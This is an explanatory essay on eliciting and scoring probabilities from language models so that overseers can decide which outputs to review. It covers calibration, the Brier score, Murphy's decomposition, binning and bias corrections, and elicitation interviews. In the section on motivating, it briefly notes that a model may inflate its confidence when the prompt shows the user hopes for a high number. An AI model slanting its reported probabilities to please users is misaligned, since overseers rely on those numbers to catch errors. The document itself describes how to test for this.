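# How to elicit trustworthy probabilities from language models

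## What a trustworthy probability is and why oversight needs one

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Chat assistants, coding agents and automatic content checkers run on such models, and the people responsible for these systems regularly need probabilities from them, such as the probability that an answer is correct, that code is safe to run, or that a bill passes by 1 June. A model will produce a number in each case, but different ways of getting the number often give different results, and a number that looks like a probability may not have the properties of one.

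Oversight means checking what an AI system produces and stopping it where necessary. It depends on trustworthy probabilities because nobody can check everything. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, recall a New York lawyer who did legal research with ChatGPT and then filed citations to cases that did not exist. A trustworthy probability that each case was real would have shown which citations to look up. The need is greater with agents, which are models that plan, call tools and act over many steps. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, warn that agents make irreparable mistakes early in a task, with high confidence, before a checker of the whole system can step in.

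### How a model turns text into probabilities

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short chunks of characters. Google Cloud's *コンテンツ生成パラメータ*, a documentation page on generation settings, gives a rule of thumb of four characters per token, or 60 to 80 words per 100 tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In sampling, the software around the model draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the probability of its first token given the question, times the probability of its second token given the question and the first token, and so on to the end.

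Temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, the software raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Temperature 1 leaves them unchanged, temperature 0.5 sharpens them to about 78%, 20% and 2%, and temperature 2 flattens them to about 47%, 33% and 19%. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, though Google Cloud warns that outputs may still vary slightly. A related setting, top-p, keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to p and discards the rest.

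In a raw language model, a token's probability estimates how often that token would come next in text like the training text. Before release, developers put the model through post-training, a second round of training that teaches it to follow instructions and answer in the way people prefer. The token's probability then also reflects which answers were rewarded in that second round. Neither probability is the chance that the answer is true, although both may track it.

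Many current systems, including Claude Fable 5.1, are also reasoning models, trained to write a long chain of thought before the answer. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, Fable 5.1 determines when and how much it thinks, and developers cannot switch the thinking off. The token probabilities of a reasoning model's answer depend on the chain of thought before it, which may differ between runs.

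### Three ways to get a number

Take the question "What is the capital of Kazakhstan?", a model that answers "Astana", and some made-up figures.

The simplest method is to ask the model for an answer and the probability that the answer is correct. The number it writes, such as "95%", is its stated probability. The model generates this number token by token, like any other text, so nothing in the process ensures that answers given 95% are correct 95% of the time.

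The token probability comes from the model's own distribution. If the model splits "Astana" into two tokens, it might give "Ast" a probability of 0.80 and "ana" a probability of 0.99 after "Ast". The answer then has probability 0.80 × 0.99, or about 0.79. Long answers get low products just because they have more tokens. Tao and colleagues correct for this by taking the nth root of the product for an answer of n tokens, which here gives 0.89.

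To measure sampling consistency, someone asks the model the question 20 times and counts each answer. If 17 runs give "Astana" and three give "Almaty", the former capital, "Astana" scores 17/20, or 0.85.

So one answer has four candidate probabilities between 0.79 and 0.95, and we can't determine from first principles which is right. Tao and colleagues list two further families of methods. One uses a second model to judge the hedging words in an answer ("probably", "might"). The other uses the model's internal activations, for instance with a hidden-state probe, a small classifier trained to predict from those activations whether the answer is correct.

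### Who can use each method

Lin and colleagues class stated probabilities and repeated sampling as black-box signals because they need only text in and text out. Both work with any model, though sampling multiplies the cost by the number of runs. Token probabilities need an interface that returns them, usually as logarithms called "logprobs", and the main commercial providers have been restricting access to them. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires requests with reasoning switched on to leave out logprobs, temperature and top-p. Reasoning can be turned off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. On earlier models, turning reasoning off has not always been enough. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers reported getting logprobs from GPT-5.1 through GPT-5.4, but several of these models returned server errors when developers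 requested two or more alternative tokens. Anthropic's compatibility layer for software written for OpenAI's models ignores requests for logprobs and returns one answer per call, according to its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page, so 20 samples take 20 calls.

Google opened access to token log probabilities (logprobs) and withdrew it from newer models about a year later. In July 2025, Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* showed developers how to read logprobs on Vertex AI, the company's cloud platform. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a 2026 post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked where they had gone, and a reply confirmed that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return them. Gemini 2.5 Flash still did, but since 18 September 2026 Google has limited the 2.5 models to people who had used them before. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 13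 October with separate guidance, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November with a migration guide. Those documents are the first place to check whether the newer models provide logprobs.

Some providers are also restricting control over temperature. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 1.0 as the only temperature the model accepts, and Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore any custom value, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. An overseer can still sample these models repeatedly and count agreeing answers, but only at the provider's temperature. Someone who needs dependable token probabilities, a choice of temperature or a hidden-state probe will usually have to run an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download.

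### What the probability is about

The target event is the statement whose probability someone wants. Three kinds come up in practice, and they differ in how anyone could check whether the probability was good.

Often the target event is that the model's own answer is correct. Most research uses quiz questions because a tester can check the answers against a key immediately. This lets the tester collect thousands of outcomes in an afternoon.

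Other target events are events in the world, such as "the bill passes by 1 June". Until the outcome is known, even a perfectly informed forecaster may have to stay at 70%. Repeated sampling can mislead badly here. Suppose the evidence supports 70% and someone asks a good model 20 times whether the bill will pass, yes or no. "Yes" is the better guess every time, so the model may well answer "yes" all 20 times. Treating that agreement as a probability would give 100% instead of 70%.

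Some rates can't be observed directly, such as the share of all conversations over the next year in which an assistant will give dangerous medical advice. No single conversation can show whether an estimate of this rate is right, and nobody will read them all, so auditors can only use a sample to put bounds on the rate. If they read 3,000 random conversations and find no case, the rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000 (at 95% confidence). If one model estimates the rate at 1 in 100,000 and another at 1 in 2,000, the audit can't rule out either estimate because both are below that bound, even though they differ by a factor of 50.

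A loosely worded question can refer to more than one kind of probability. "How likely is it that this code is harmful?" could mean the chance that the model has classified the code correctly, the chance that running it tonight will do damage, or the share of similar programs that do damage. The correct answers may be 90%, 2% and 15% respectively.

### Calibration and resolution

A model's probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% should be correct. Tao and colleagues write this condition in terms of uncertainty; in terms of confidence, it is P(correct | confidence = c) = c for every c. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so whether a single answer given 80% is right or wrong doesn't show that 80% was a bad number.

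Calibration is easy to achieve and isn't enough to make a probability useful. If a model gets 90% of its answers right, a program can be perfectly calibrated by attaching "90%" to every answer without reading it. That number is the base rate, the overall frequency of correct answers. These probabilities don't help someone decide which answers to check, because doubtful answers get the same number as solid ones. They lack resolution, which is how much the outcome frequencies differ between cases that received different probabilities.

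The opposite failure is high resolution with poor calibration. A forecaster who gives 55% to every answer that turns out right and 45% to every answer that turns out wrong separates the two perfectly, but is badly calibrated because the answers given 55% are always right. Murphy's decomposition, developed for verifying weather forecasts, measures resolution and calibration separately. Tao and colleagues found, across 80 models, that good calibration did not necessarily bring good ranking of right answers above wrong ones.

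### The threshold rule

Oversight turns a probability into a decision by comparing it with a threshold, and the costs of the two possible mistakes fix where the threshold lies. Let p be the probability that an answer is wrong. Reviewing the answer costs r whether or not it is wrong. Releasing it unreviewed costs nothing if it is right and L if it is wrong, so the expected cost of release is p × L. Review is the cheaper choice when p × L > r, that is, when

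p > r/L.

If a review costs $5 and a released error costs $100, the threshold for the probability of error is 5%, so only answers with at least 95% confidence should go out unchecked. This idea is much older than language models. Lin and colleagues cite a 1970 paper by Chow among the early work on confidence and selective prediction.

The derivation assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only a share c, a reviewed answer still carries an expected cost of (1 − c) × p × L. Review then prevents less loss, so the error probability needed to justify it rises to r/(cL). In the example, this threshold is 10% if reviewers miss half the errors.

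The rule gives the cheapest decision only if p is right. Keep the $5 review, the $100 error and the perfect reviewers, let 10% of all answers be wrong, and apply the rule to five forecasters who take their own numbers at face value:

| Confidence the forecaster states | Decision under the rule | Average cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 97% for every answer | release everything | $10.00 |
| 90% for every answer (the base rate) | review everything | $5.00 |
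| 55% for right answers, 45% for wrong ones | review everything | $5.00 |
| 99% for one half, 81% for the other, both calibrated | release the first half, review the second | $3.00 |
| 100% for right answers, 0% for wrong ones | review only the wrong answers | $0.50 |

The overconfident forecaster in the top row is only seven points off, but following it costs twice as much as ignoring it and reviewing everything. Following the calibrated base rate avoids that extra cost but saves no work. The forecaster with 55% and 45% has all the information that the bottom row has, but the rule makes no use of it because the probabilities are on the wrong scale. Someone who knows the outcomes of past cases can fix this by relabelling 55% as 100% and 45% as 0%, but no relabelling helps the base-rate forecaster.

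If a group of answers is wrong with frequency q, an inaccurate probability p does harm only when p and q fall on opposite sides of the threshold, because only then does it lead to the wrong decision. The loss per answer is then the gap between q × L and r. A model that estimates the risk of error at 30% when it is really 60% makes a large mistake, but it costs nothing because the overseer would review the answers either way. A model that estimates 3% when the risk is 15% costs the overseer an extra $10 per answer. An underconfident model that estimates 10% when the risk is 1% wastes $4 per answer on needless checks, and on a busy system those checks also take reviewers' time away from the cases that need it.

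When the stakes are high, the threshold is close to zero, where probabilities are hardest to verify. For the lawyer, looking up a citation takes minutes, while filing a false one can damage a career. If filing a false citation is 1,000 times as bad as having to look one up, the lawyer can skip the check only when the probability of error is below 0.1%. To confirm that a model's "99.9%" is reliable, someone would have to look up about 3,000 citations that were given that probability and find that all of them are genuine.

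## Scoring probabilities with the Brier score and Murphy's decomposition

To score a method, an overseer needs a record that pairs each of its probabilities with an outcome, 1 if the target event happened and 0 if it didn't. Take an invented record of 1,000 answers from one model, 700 of them correct. Two methods, A and B, have each attached to every answer a probability that it is correct:

| Method | Probability | Answers | Correct | Share correct |
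|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 800 | 600 | 0.75 |
| A | 0.80 | 200 | 100 | 0.50 |
| B | 1.00 | 500 | 450 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.60 | 300 | 180 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.40 | 200 | 70 | 0.35 |

Method A is overconfident at both of its values. Method B is wrongly certain about 50 answers, but its other two values are close to the observed shares.

### The Brier score

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between probability and outcome. For N answers with probabilities pᵢ and outcomes yᵢ,

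Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

A Brier score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Under method A, each correct answer at 0.95 has a squared error of 0.05² = 0.0025, and each wrong one has a squared error of 0.95² = 0.9025. At 0.80, the squared errors are 0.04 and 0.64. The 1,000 squared errors add up to 250, so their mean, A's Brier score, is 0.250. The same calculation for B gives 0.168.

The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so the original scores run from 0 to 2 and are double the ones used here. Brier was worried about forecasters who studied the scoring system instead of the weather and then forecast something other than what they expected. Squared error gives them no reason to. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p and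 reports q. The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The report affects only the first term, which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so reporting the true belief is the only best policy. A score with this property is called strictly proper. Absolute error, the absolute difference between probability and outcome, is not strictly proper. Someone who believes 70% expects an absolute error of 0.42 from reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 from reporting 1.0, so an overseer who ranked methods by absolute error would favour overconfident ones.

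The Brier score is one of many strictly proper scores. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) also lists the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. The logarithmic score penalizes errors at extreme probabilities much more heavily. Each of B's 50 wrong answers at probability 1.0 scores 1 under the Brier score and infinity under the logarithmic score. This difference matters when the review threshold is close to zero, as it was for the lawyer's citations. If 1% of a group of answers are wrong, stating 99.9% instead of 99% raises the expected Brier score by less than 1% but the expected logarithmic score by about 25%. Computing both is worthwhile for high-stakes work.

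### Splitting the score into three terms

A's score is worse than B's, but the score alone doesn't show whether the problem is the probabilities A gives or what A knows about the answers. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into parts that separate the two. His derivation was long. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out a shorter one step by step, starting by grouping answers that received the same probability.

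Let group k hold all answers with probability pₖ. Write wₖ for the group's share of all answers, qₖ for the share of its answers that are correct, and b for the share correct overall (the base rate). Within the group, a fraction qₖ of the answers cost (1 − pₖ)² each and the rest cost pₖ² each. Their average cost is

qₖ(1 − pₖ)² + (1 − qₖ)pₖ² = (pₖ − qₖ)² + qₖ(1 − qₖ).

This is the identity that proved the score proper, with the observed frequency qₖ in place of the belief p and the stated value pₖ in place of the report q. Averaging over the groups gives

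Brier = Σ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² + Σ wₖqₖ(1 − qₖ).

The second sum is large when the groups mix right and wrong answers. The frequencies qₖ average to b, and the average of their squares is b² plus their variance, so the second sum equals b(1 − b) − Σ wₖ(qₖ − b)². Putting this in gives Murphy's decomposition:

Brier = REL − RES + UNC, where

REL = Σ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)²
RES = Σ wₖ(qₖ − b)²
UNC = b(1 − b).

REL is the calibration error, the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. Meteorologists call it "reliability", although a high value means the probabilities are unreliable.

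RES is the resolution, the variance of the groups' frequencies around the base rate. The stated values pₖ don't appear in it. Halving all of a method's probabilities would leave its resolution unchanged, because the same answers would still be grouped together.

UNC is the variance of the outcome and does not depend on the probabilities. It is highest, at 0.25, when half the answers are correct, and falls to zero when all or none are correct.

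For method A the terms are

REL = 0.8 × (0.95 − 0.75)² + 0.2 × (0.80 − 0.50)² = 0.050
RES = 0.8 × (0.75 − 0.70)² + 0.2 × (0.50 − 0.70)² = 0.010
UNC = 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.210

and 0.050 − 0.010 + 0.210 gives back the 0.250 computed directly. For method B, REL is 0.0055 and RES is 0.0475, so the score is 0.168. B wins on both counts. It has about a ninth of A's calibration error and almost five times A's resolution.

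In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert interprets the same terms using the Brier scores of three forecasts: the original probabilities, relabelled probabilities in which each group gets its own observed frequency, and a constant forecast of the base rate. REL is the improvement from relabelling, RES is the margin by which the relabelled probabilities beat the constant forecast, and UNC is the constant forecast's score. Relabelling would improve A's score from 0.250 to 0.200, which is only 0.010 better than a constant forecast of 0.7.

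*The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020) describes calibration as freedom from systematic mistakes and resolution as information content. Relabelling the probabilities removes systematic mistakes, but adding missing information requires something else, such as a better question, another elicitation method or a stronger model.

### The constant forecast as a benchmark

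The base-rate forecast, here 0.7 for every answer, has no calibration error and no resolution, so its Brier score equals UNC, 0.210. Uninformative as it is, it beats method A. The Brier skill score measures a method against this benchmark:

Skill = 1 − Brier/UNC = (RES − REL)/UNC.

A perfect method scores 1, the constant scores 0, and a negative value means that the method's calibration error outweighs its resolution.

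| Method | REL | RES | Brier | Skill | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.250 | −0.19 | 0.22 | 0.595 |
| B | 0.0055 | 0.0475 | 0.168 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.774 |
| Constant 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |

Real forecasts can have the same problem as Method A. Dimitriadis and colleagues scored daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, in the monsoon months of 2016. One set came from a leading system, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' ensemble, which runs 52 simulations and counts how many produce rain. Sampling consistency counts matching answers in much the same way. The ensemble's Brier score was 0.266, worse than the 0.244 that a constant forecast of the local rain frequency would have scored. The ensemble had resolution (0.044), but its calibration error was larger (0.066). A simple statistical model fitted to past data scored 0.206.

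Pohle found the opposite pattern in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. Its forecasts of inflation and growth showed no sign of miscalibration, but those for the next quarter were much less accurate than those for the current quarter because they had less resolution. A check of calibration alone would have missed this difference. Brier warned in 1950 against relying on such checks, and noted that the most useful forecasts usually lie near 0 or 1.

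The constant has an unfair advantage because whoever sets it must know the base rate b. A constant c scores UNC + (c − b)², so an overseer who guessed 0.6 from last month's answers would score 0.220, which is still better than A's score.

### What ECE and AUROC leave out

Papers on language models more often report two other measures. The expected calibration error (ECE) is computed by grouping answers into bins of similar confidence. It is the average absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. For A, the ECE is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.22.

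AUROC is the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) notes that ties count half. Method A's record contains 700 × 300 = 210,000 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The correct answer has higher confidence in 60,000 pairs and ties in 130,000, so AUROC is (60,000 + 65,000)/210,000, or about 0.595.

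ECE does not measure resolution. The constant method has the best ECE of the three in the table, at zero, so selecting methods by ECE alone favours probabilities that hardly vary. Binning can also hide calibration errors. Suppose a method gives 0.81 to 500 answers of which 89% are correct, and 0.89 to another 500 of which 81% are correct. Both values are off by eight points, and they rank the two groups in the wrong order. But if a single bin covers 0.8 to 0.9, its average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so ECE is zero.

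AUROC, by contrast, depends only on the order of the stated probabilities, so it can't detect miscalibration. If method A stated 0.02 and 0.01 instead of 0.95 and 0.80, its AUROC would still be 0.595, but its Brier score would rise from 0.250 to 0.674. The two versions would lead to very different decisions under a threshold rule.

AUROC is not a perfect stand-in for resolution either. Suppose a detector identifies 100 of the 300 wrong answers with certainty and gives them probability 0, then gives the remaining 900 answers their true frequency of 0.78. Its AUROC is 0.667, well below B's 0.774. But its resolution is higher, at 0.054 against B's 0.0475, and its Brier score is better, at 0.156 against 0.168. The ties among the 900 answers lower its AUROC, while the 100 answers it is certain about add heavily to its resolution.

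Delong and Wüthrich (2026), in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, trace such disagreements to a general problem. The statistician David Hand had shown that AUROC in effect averages the loss from wrong decisions over a range of relative weights for false positives and false negatives, and that this range depends on the scores of the method under test. AUROC therefore measures different methods by different standards. Delong and Wüthrich extend the result from yes-or-no outcomes to numerical predictions and prefer Murphy's terms for choosing between models. AUROC remains useful for raw scores that aren't meant as probabilities, but an overseer who intends to act on the numbers needs REL and RES.

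### The residual that binning leaves

Murphy's decomposition is exact when a method uses a handful of values, as A and B do. Token probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1, and few answers share the same one. If every answer is in its own group, each qₖ is either 0 or 1, so RES equals UNC and REL equals the whole Brier score. This happens with any method, so even random numbers get perfect resolution.

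The usual way out is to put similar values into one bin and to use the bin's average as pₖ. The three terms then no longer add up to the Brier score. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, worked out what is missing. The full sum is

Brier = REL − RES + UNC + WBV − WBC,

where WBV is the variance of the probabilities inside the bins, and WBC is twice their covariance with the outcomes there.

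Sorting Method B's values into just two bins, above and below 0.5, shows the effect. The upper bin merges the 500 answers at 1.0 with the 300 at 0.6. Its average probability is 0.85, and 78.75% of its answers are correct. REL falls from 0.0055 to 0.0036 and RES from 0.0475 to 0.0306, so the three terms give 0.183 instead of 0.168. Adding WBV (0.030) and subtracting WBC (0.045) brings the total back to 0.168. The merged bin hides that answers at 1.0 are right far more often than answers at 0.6.

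Stephenson and colleagues recommend adding the two extra terms to resolution, which in the example brings resolution back to 0.0456, close to the unbinned value. Siegert prefers to add the residual to REL, which would make REL −0.011 here. A negative value means that relabelling by these bins would make the probabilities worse, so the bins are too coarse.

The residual can be large in real data. In 4,928 forecasts of Pacific sea temperature, Stephenson and colleagues found that the three-term sum exceeded the true Brier score of 0.19 by up to 25% when they used few bins. Both REL and RES grew with the number of bins. A reported REL or ECE therefore means little without the number of bins and the method used to draw them.

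### Why small samples inflate REL and RES

More bins shrink the residual, but they leave fewer answers in each bin, so chance distorts the observed frequencies more. If a method is perfectly calibrated and the true rate in a bin of 20 answers is 80%, the observed share will often be 70% or 90%, and the squared gap enters REL as calibration error. For a bin of nₖ answers with true rate qₖ, the squared gap averages qₖ(1 − qₖ)/nₖ. REL weights each bin by nₖ/N, which cancels the bin's size, so each bin adds about qₖ(1 − qₖ)/N and the total bias grows with the number of bins. With 200 answers in ten bins, all with a true rate of 80%, the bias is 0.008, more than method B's entire REL.

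Chance also makes groups look more different from one another than they are, which usually inflates RES by a similar amount. Ferro and Fricker (2012) found that the standard formulas overestimate REL and underestimate UNC, while RES can err in either direction. They also proved that no decomposition can be free of bias, and proposed a correction that removes most of it. With oₖ correct answers in a group of nₖ, the correction first computes

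S = (1/N) Σ oₖ(nₖ − oₖ) / (nₖ(nₖ − 1)),

leaving out groups with a single answer. It subtracts S from REL, subtracts S − UNC/(N − 1) from RES and adds UNC/(N − 1) to UNC. The Brier score itself stays the same.

The correction hardly changes the results for the 1,000 answers, moving A's REL from 0.0500 to 0.0496 and its RES from 0.0100 to 0.0098. It would matter more if the overseer had only 50 answers in the same proportions, with 40 at 0.95, of which 30 are correct, and 10 at 0.80, of which 5 are correct. The uncorrected terms would stay the same, but the corrected REL would be 0.041 and the corrected RES would be 0.005, because half of A's apparent resolution is what chance alone would be expected to produce.

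*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) tested the correction on simulated forecasts with known true values. In 100 records of 250 forecasts each, the standard formulas overestimated both REL and RES by 0.003 on average. With the correction, the average errors were −0.001 for REL and −0.0003 for RES. Corrected terms can become slightly negative in a small record, and Siegert gives an adjustment that stops the correction before that happens.

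*Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that the uncorrected decomposition overstates how much recalibrating a method, by relabelling its values, could improve its score. Method A's relabelled score of 0.200 uses the same outcomes to choose the labels and to grade them, so the score would be somewhat worse on fresh answers.

### Letting the data choose the bins

Dimitriadis and colleagues propose a method called CORP that avoids choosing bins by hand. In one of their examples, a set of 86 rain forecasts for Niamey, moving from 9 equal bins to 10 or 11 drastically changed how well calibrated the forecasts looked. CORP assumes only that the true frequency never falls as the stated probability rises.

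The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm applies this assumption. It sorts the answers from lowest to highest stated probability and first treats each answer's outcome, 0 or 1, as a frequency. Wherever a frequency is higher than the next one, it merges the two groups and assigns the merged group its pooled frequency. It repeats this until the frequencies never fall as the stated probability rises.

As an example, five answers have probabilities 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. Only the second and third outcomes are out of order, so the algorithm merges those answers at 0.5, and the relabelled probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The three Brier scores in Siegert's reading of the decomposition are then 0.19 for the original probabilities, 0.10 for the relabelled ones and 0.24 for the constant base rate of 0.6. Calibration error is 0.19 − 0.10 = 0.09 and resolution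 is 0.24 − 0.10 = 0.14. Murphy's formulas, with each answer in its own group, would have given a calibration error of 0.19 and a resolution of 0.24.

CORP's terms always add up exactly and are never negative. Dimitriadis and colleagues call them miscalibration (MCB) and discrimination (DSC), and proved that they equal REL and RES when a method uses a few distinct values and the observed frequencies rise with those values. Methods A and B meet both conditions, so CORP doesn't change any of the numbers in the earlier tables.

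CORP still fits its labels to the same outcomes it then scores, so its terms are much too flattering in a record as small as the five answers above. Its assumption can also hide a fault. If a model's answers at 99% were right less often than its answers at 90%, the algorithm would merge the two groups and the plot would not show the reversal. Dimitriadis and colleagues treat such reversals as artifacts of chance, which is reasonable for weather forecasts. But a language model might well default to "99%" on some kinds of question, so it makes sense to check how often answers at each common value were right before running CORP.

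### Error bars

Even an unbiased estimate varies from one sample of questions to the next. Siegert simulated records of 250 forecasts with a true REL of 0.034 and a true RES of 0.029, which makes the forecasts slightly worse than a constant forecast of the base rate. The estimate of REL had a standard deviation of 0.012, more than twice the gap between the two terms.

The bootstrap is the most flexible way to put an interval around any of these measures. A program draws 1,000 answers at random, with replacement, from the record of 1,000, so some answers appear several times and others not at all. It computes the measure on this new record and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Siegert also derived formulas that approximate the spread without resampling. In the simulations, intervals of two standard deviations on each side contained the true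 value in 91 to 97 of 100 trials.

In the example, Siegert's formulas give a REL of 0.050 ± 0.013 and a RES of 0.010 ± 0.006 for A, and a REL of 0.0055 ± 0.003 and a RES of 0.0475 ± 0.012 for B. A thousand answers are enough to show that B is better on both terms.

To compare two methods, the program should score both on each resampled record and keep the difference, because hard questions tend to worsen both scores. Method A's Brier score is uncertain by about 0.024 either way. Its deficit of 0.040 against the constant 0.7 is uncertain by only about 0.013, so the deficit is real. With 50 answers in the same proportions, the uncertainty in the difference would be about 0.056, which is too large to tell whether A was worse than the constant.

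These intervals assume that the answers are independent, as do those of Dimitriadis and colleagues. A test set of 250 questions, each in four wordings, has 1,000 answers but provides much less evidence than 1,000 independent answers would. The program should then resample whole questions, with all four wordings, instead of single answers. The bootstrap also doesn't remove the upward bias of REL and RES. Resampling adds further chance variation, so the analyst should compute the bias-corrected terms for each resample. An R function from BSC, the supercomputing centre in Barcelona, returns the standard, within-bin and bias-corrected terms.

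### Why Brier scores don't transfer between data sets

Raw Brier scores can rank methods in exactly the wrong order when the quizzes differ in difficulty. Suppose another team reports a Brier score of 0.05, compared with method B's 0.168, on an easier quiz where its model gets 95% of the answers right. UNC on that quiz is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, which is also the score for a constant 0.95, so the team's method does slightly worse than giving every answer the same probability. On a hard quiz with half the answers correct, UNC is 0.25, and a perfectly calibrated method with a resolution of, say, 0.07 would score 0.18, which is worse than B's score even though its resolution is higher.

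The Brier score changes with the share of correct answers, even when confidence values keep the same distribution within the correct answers and within the wrong ones. Prati and Johari show that AUROC doesn't have this weakness.

Using the same questions for everyone solves the problem when the target event lies in the world, such as "the bill passes by 1 June", because every forecaster faces the same outcome and UNC is the same for all. UNC can still differ when the target event is that the model's own answer is correct, because each model gives its own answers. A model that gets 90% of a quiz right has a UNC of 0.09, and one that gets 70% right has a UNC of 0.21. The stronger model will usually have the lower Brier score even if its probabilities don't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The same can happen when comparing two methods on one model, if sampling consistency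 scores the most frequent of 20 answers and the stated probability refers to a single answer. The comparison is fair only if both methods assign a probability to the same answer.

Dividing by UNC, as the skill score does, only partly solves this problem. Suppose a test set combines 500 easy questions, of which the model gets 95% right, with 500 hard ones, of which it gets 45% right, so the overall share correct is again 0.7. A program that assigns 0.95 to every easy question and 0.45 to every hard one can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones within either group, yet it has a resolution of 0.0625 and a skill score of 0.30, better than method B's 0.20.

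The remedy is a stronger reference forecast. Siegert argues that the reference should be the forecast people would use if the method were unavailable, and that the overall base rate is often too weak. In forecasts of European summer temperature, Siegert replaced the long-run average with a prediction based on the previous year's temperature, and the measured resolution fell by almost half. For a language model, a sensible reference is the model's past accuracy on the same type of question. Against that reference, the program that only distinguishes easy questions from hard ones has zero skill.

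## Framing the question: what decision analysis teaches about elicitation

Asking better questions is one way to get more informative probabilities. Decision analysts, who advise organizations on choices under uncertainty, worked on this decades ago because they needed probabilities from engineers, sales managers and scientists. They call the process elicitation, or probability encoding.

The Decision Analysis Group at Stanford Research Institute (SRI) developed an interview for eliciting probabilities. *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël von Holstein, 1975) outlines the group's practice, and *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Staël von Holstein and Matheson, 1978) gives the full procedure. The interview has five stages: motivating, structuring, conditioning, encoding and verifying. It takes 30 to 90 minutes, and in about half of cases the stages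 before encoding take longer than encoding does.

A prompt that only asks a language model for a probability starts at the fourth stage. In Staël von Holstein and Matheson's experience with similar shortcuts for people, questionnaires without an interviewer usually led to serious biases, and interviews run by a computer program almost always gave ranges that were too narrow.

### Motivating

The interviewer first explains what the number is for and looks for reasons the expert might report it too high or too low. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, distinguish biases caused by motives from those caused by faulty thinking. A project manager may overstate a project's prospects to keep its funding. A sales manager may understate expected sales because a low forecast is easy to beat. The remedy is to discuss these incentives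 openly and explain that a probability isn't a commitment.

A language model has no bonus or reputation at stake, so most of this conversation is unnecessary. Its answers can still be biased, because post-training rewarded replies that people liked and a prompt can reveal which reply would be welcome. For example, "We want to ship tonight, how likely is it that this code is safe?" suggests that the user hopes for a high number. An overseer can test for this bias by asking the question neutrally, with a hint that a high number is welcome, and with a hint that a low one is, each in a separate conversation. If the numbers differ consistently, the hints are affecting them.

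### Structuring and the clarity test

The second stage defines the target event. Staël von Holstein and Matheson's test is to imagine a clairvoyant and ask whether this person could state the outcome without requesting clarification. Analysts now usually call it the clarity test. "The price of wheat in 1980" fails because the clairvoyant would need to know the quantity, the kind of wheat, the date, the exchange, and whether to give the buying or the selling price. Their improved version is the closing price of 10,000 bushels on June 30, 1980 at the Chicago Commodity Exchange. (It still leaves out the kind of wheat, which was on their own list.)

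An overseer's question about code might need three rewrites:

| Question | What the clairvoyant would still have to ask |
|---|---|
| Is this code harmful? | Harmful to what, and under what conditions? |
| Will this script damage our files if we run it tonight? | Which version, on which machine, with whose permissions? What counts as damage? |
| If version 14 of the script runs once on the backup server at 02:00 UTC on 12 January 2027, under the backup account, will it delete files it shouldn't? | Which files shouldn't it delete, and who decides? |
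| If version 14 runs as above, will the server's audit log at 03:00 UTC show that it deleted or changed any file outside the folder /cache? | Nothing |

The last version is precise but narrower than the first. A script that leaves the files intact but emails them to a stranger would pass, so that risk needs its own question. The event is also conditional on the script being run. If reviewers block every script that looks dangerous, the scoring record will cover only scripts that looked safe, unless someone runs the blocked ones on an isolated copy of the server.

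Defining the event precisely matters at least as much for a model as for a person. An expert who finds a question unclear can ask what it means, but a model will often just pick a reading and answer. It may pick different readings in different runs, and the resulting spread in its answers looks like uncertainty about the world. A quick check is to have the model restate the event several times, and list what would count as "yes", before it gives any number. If the restatements differ, the question needs to be worded more precisely.

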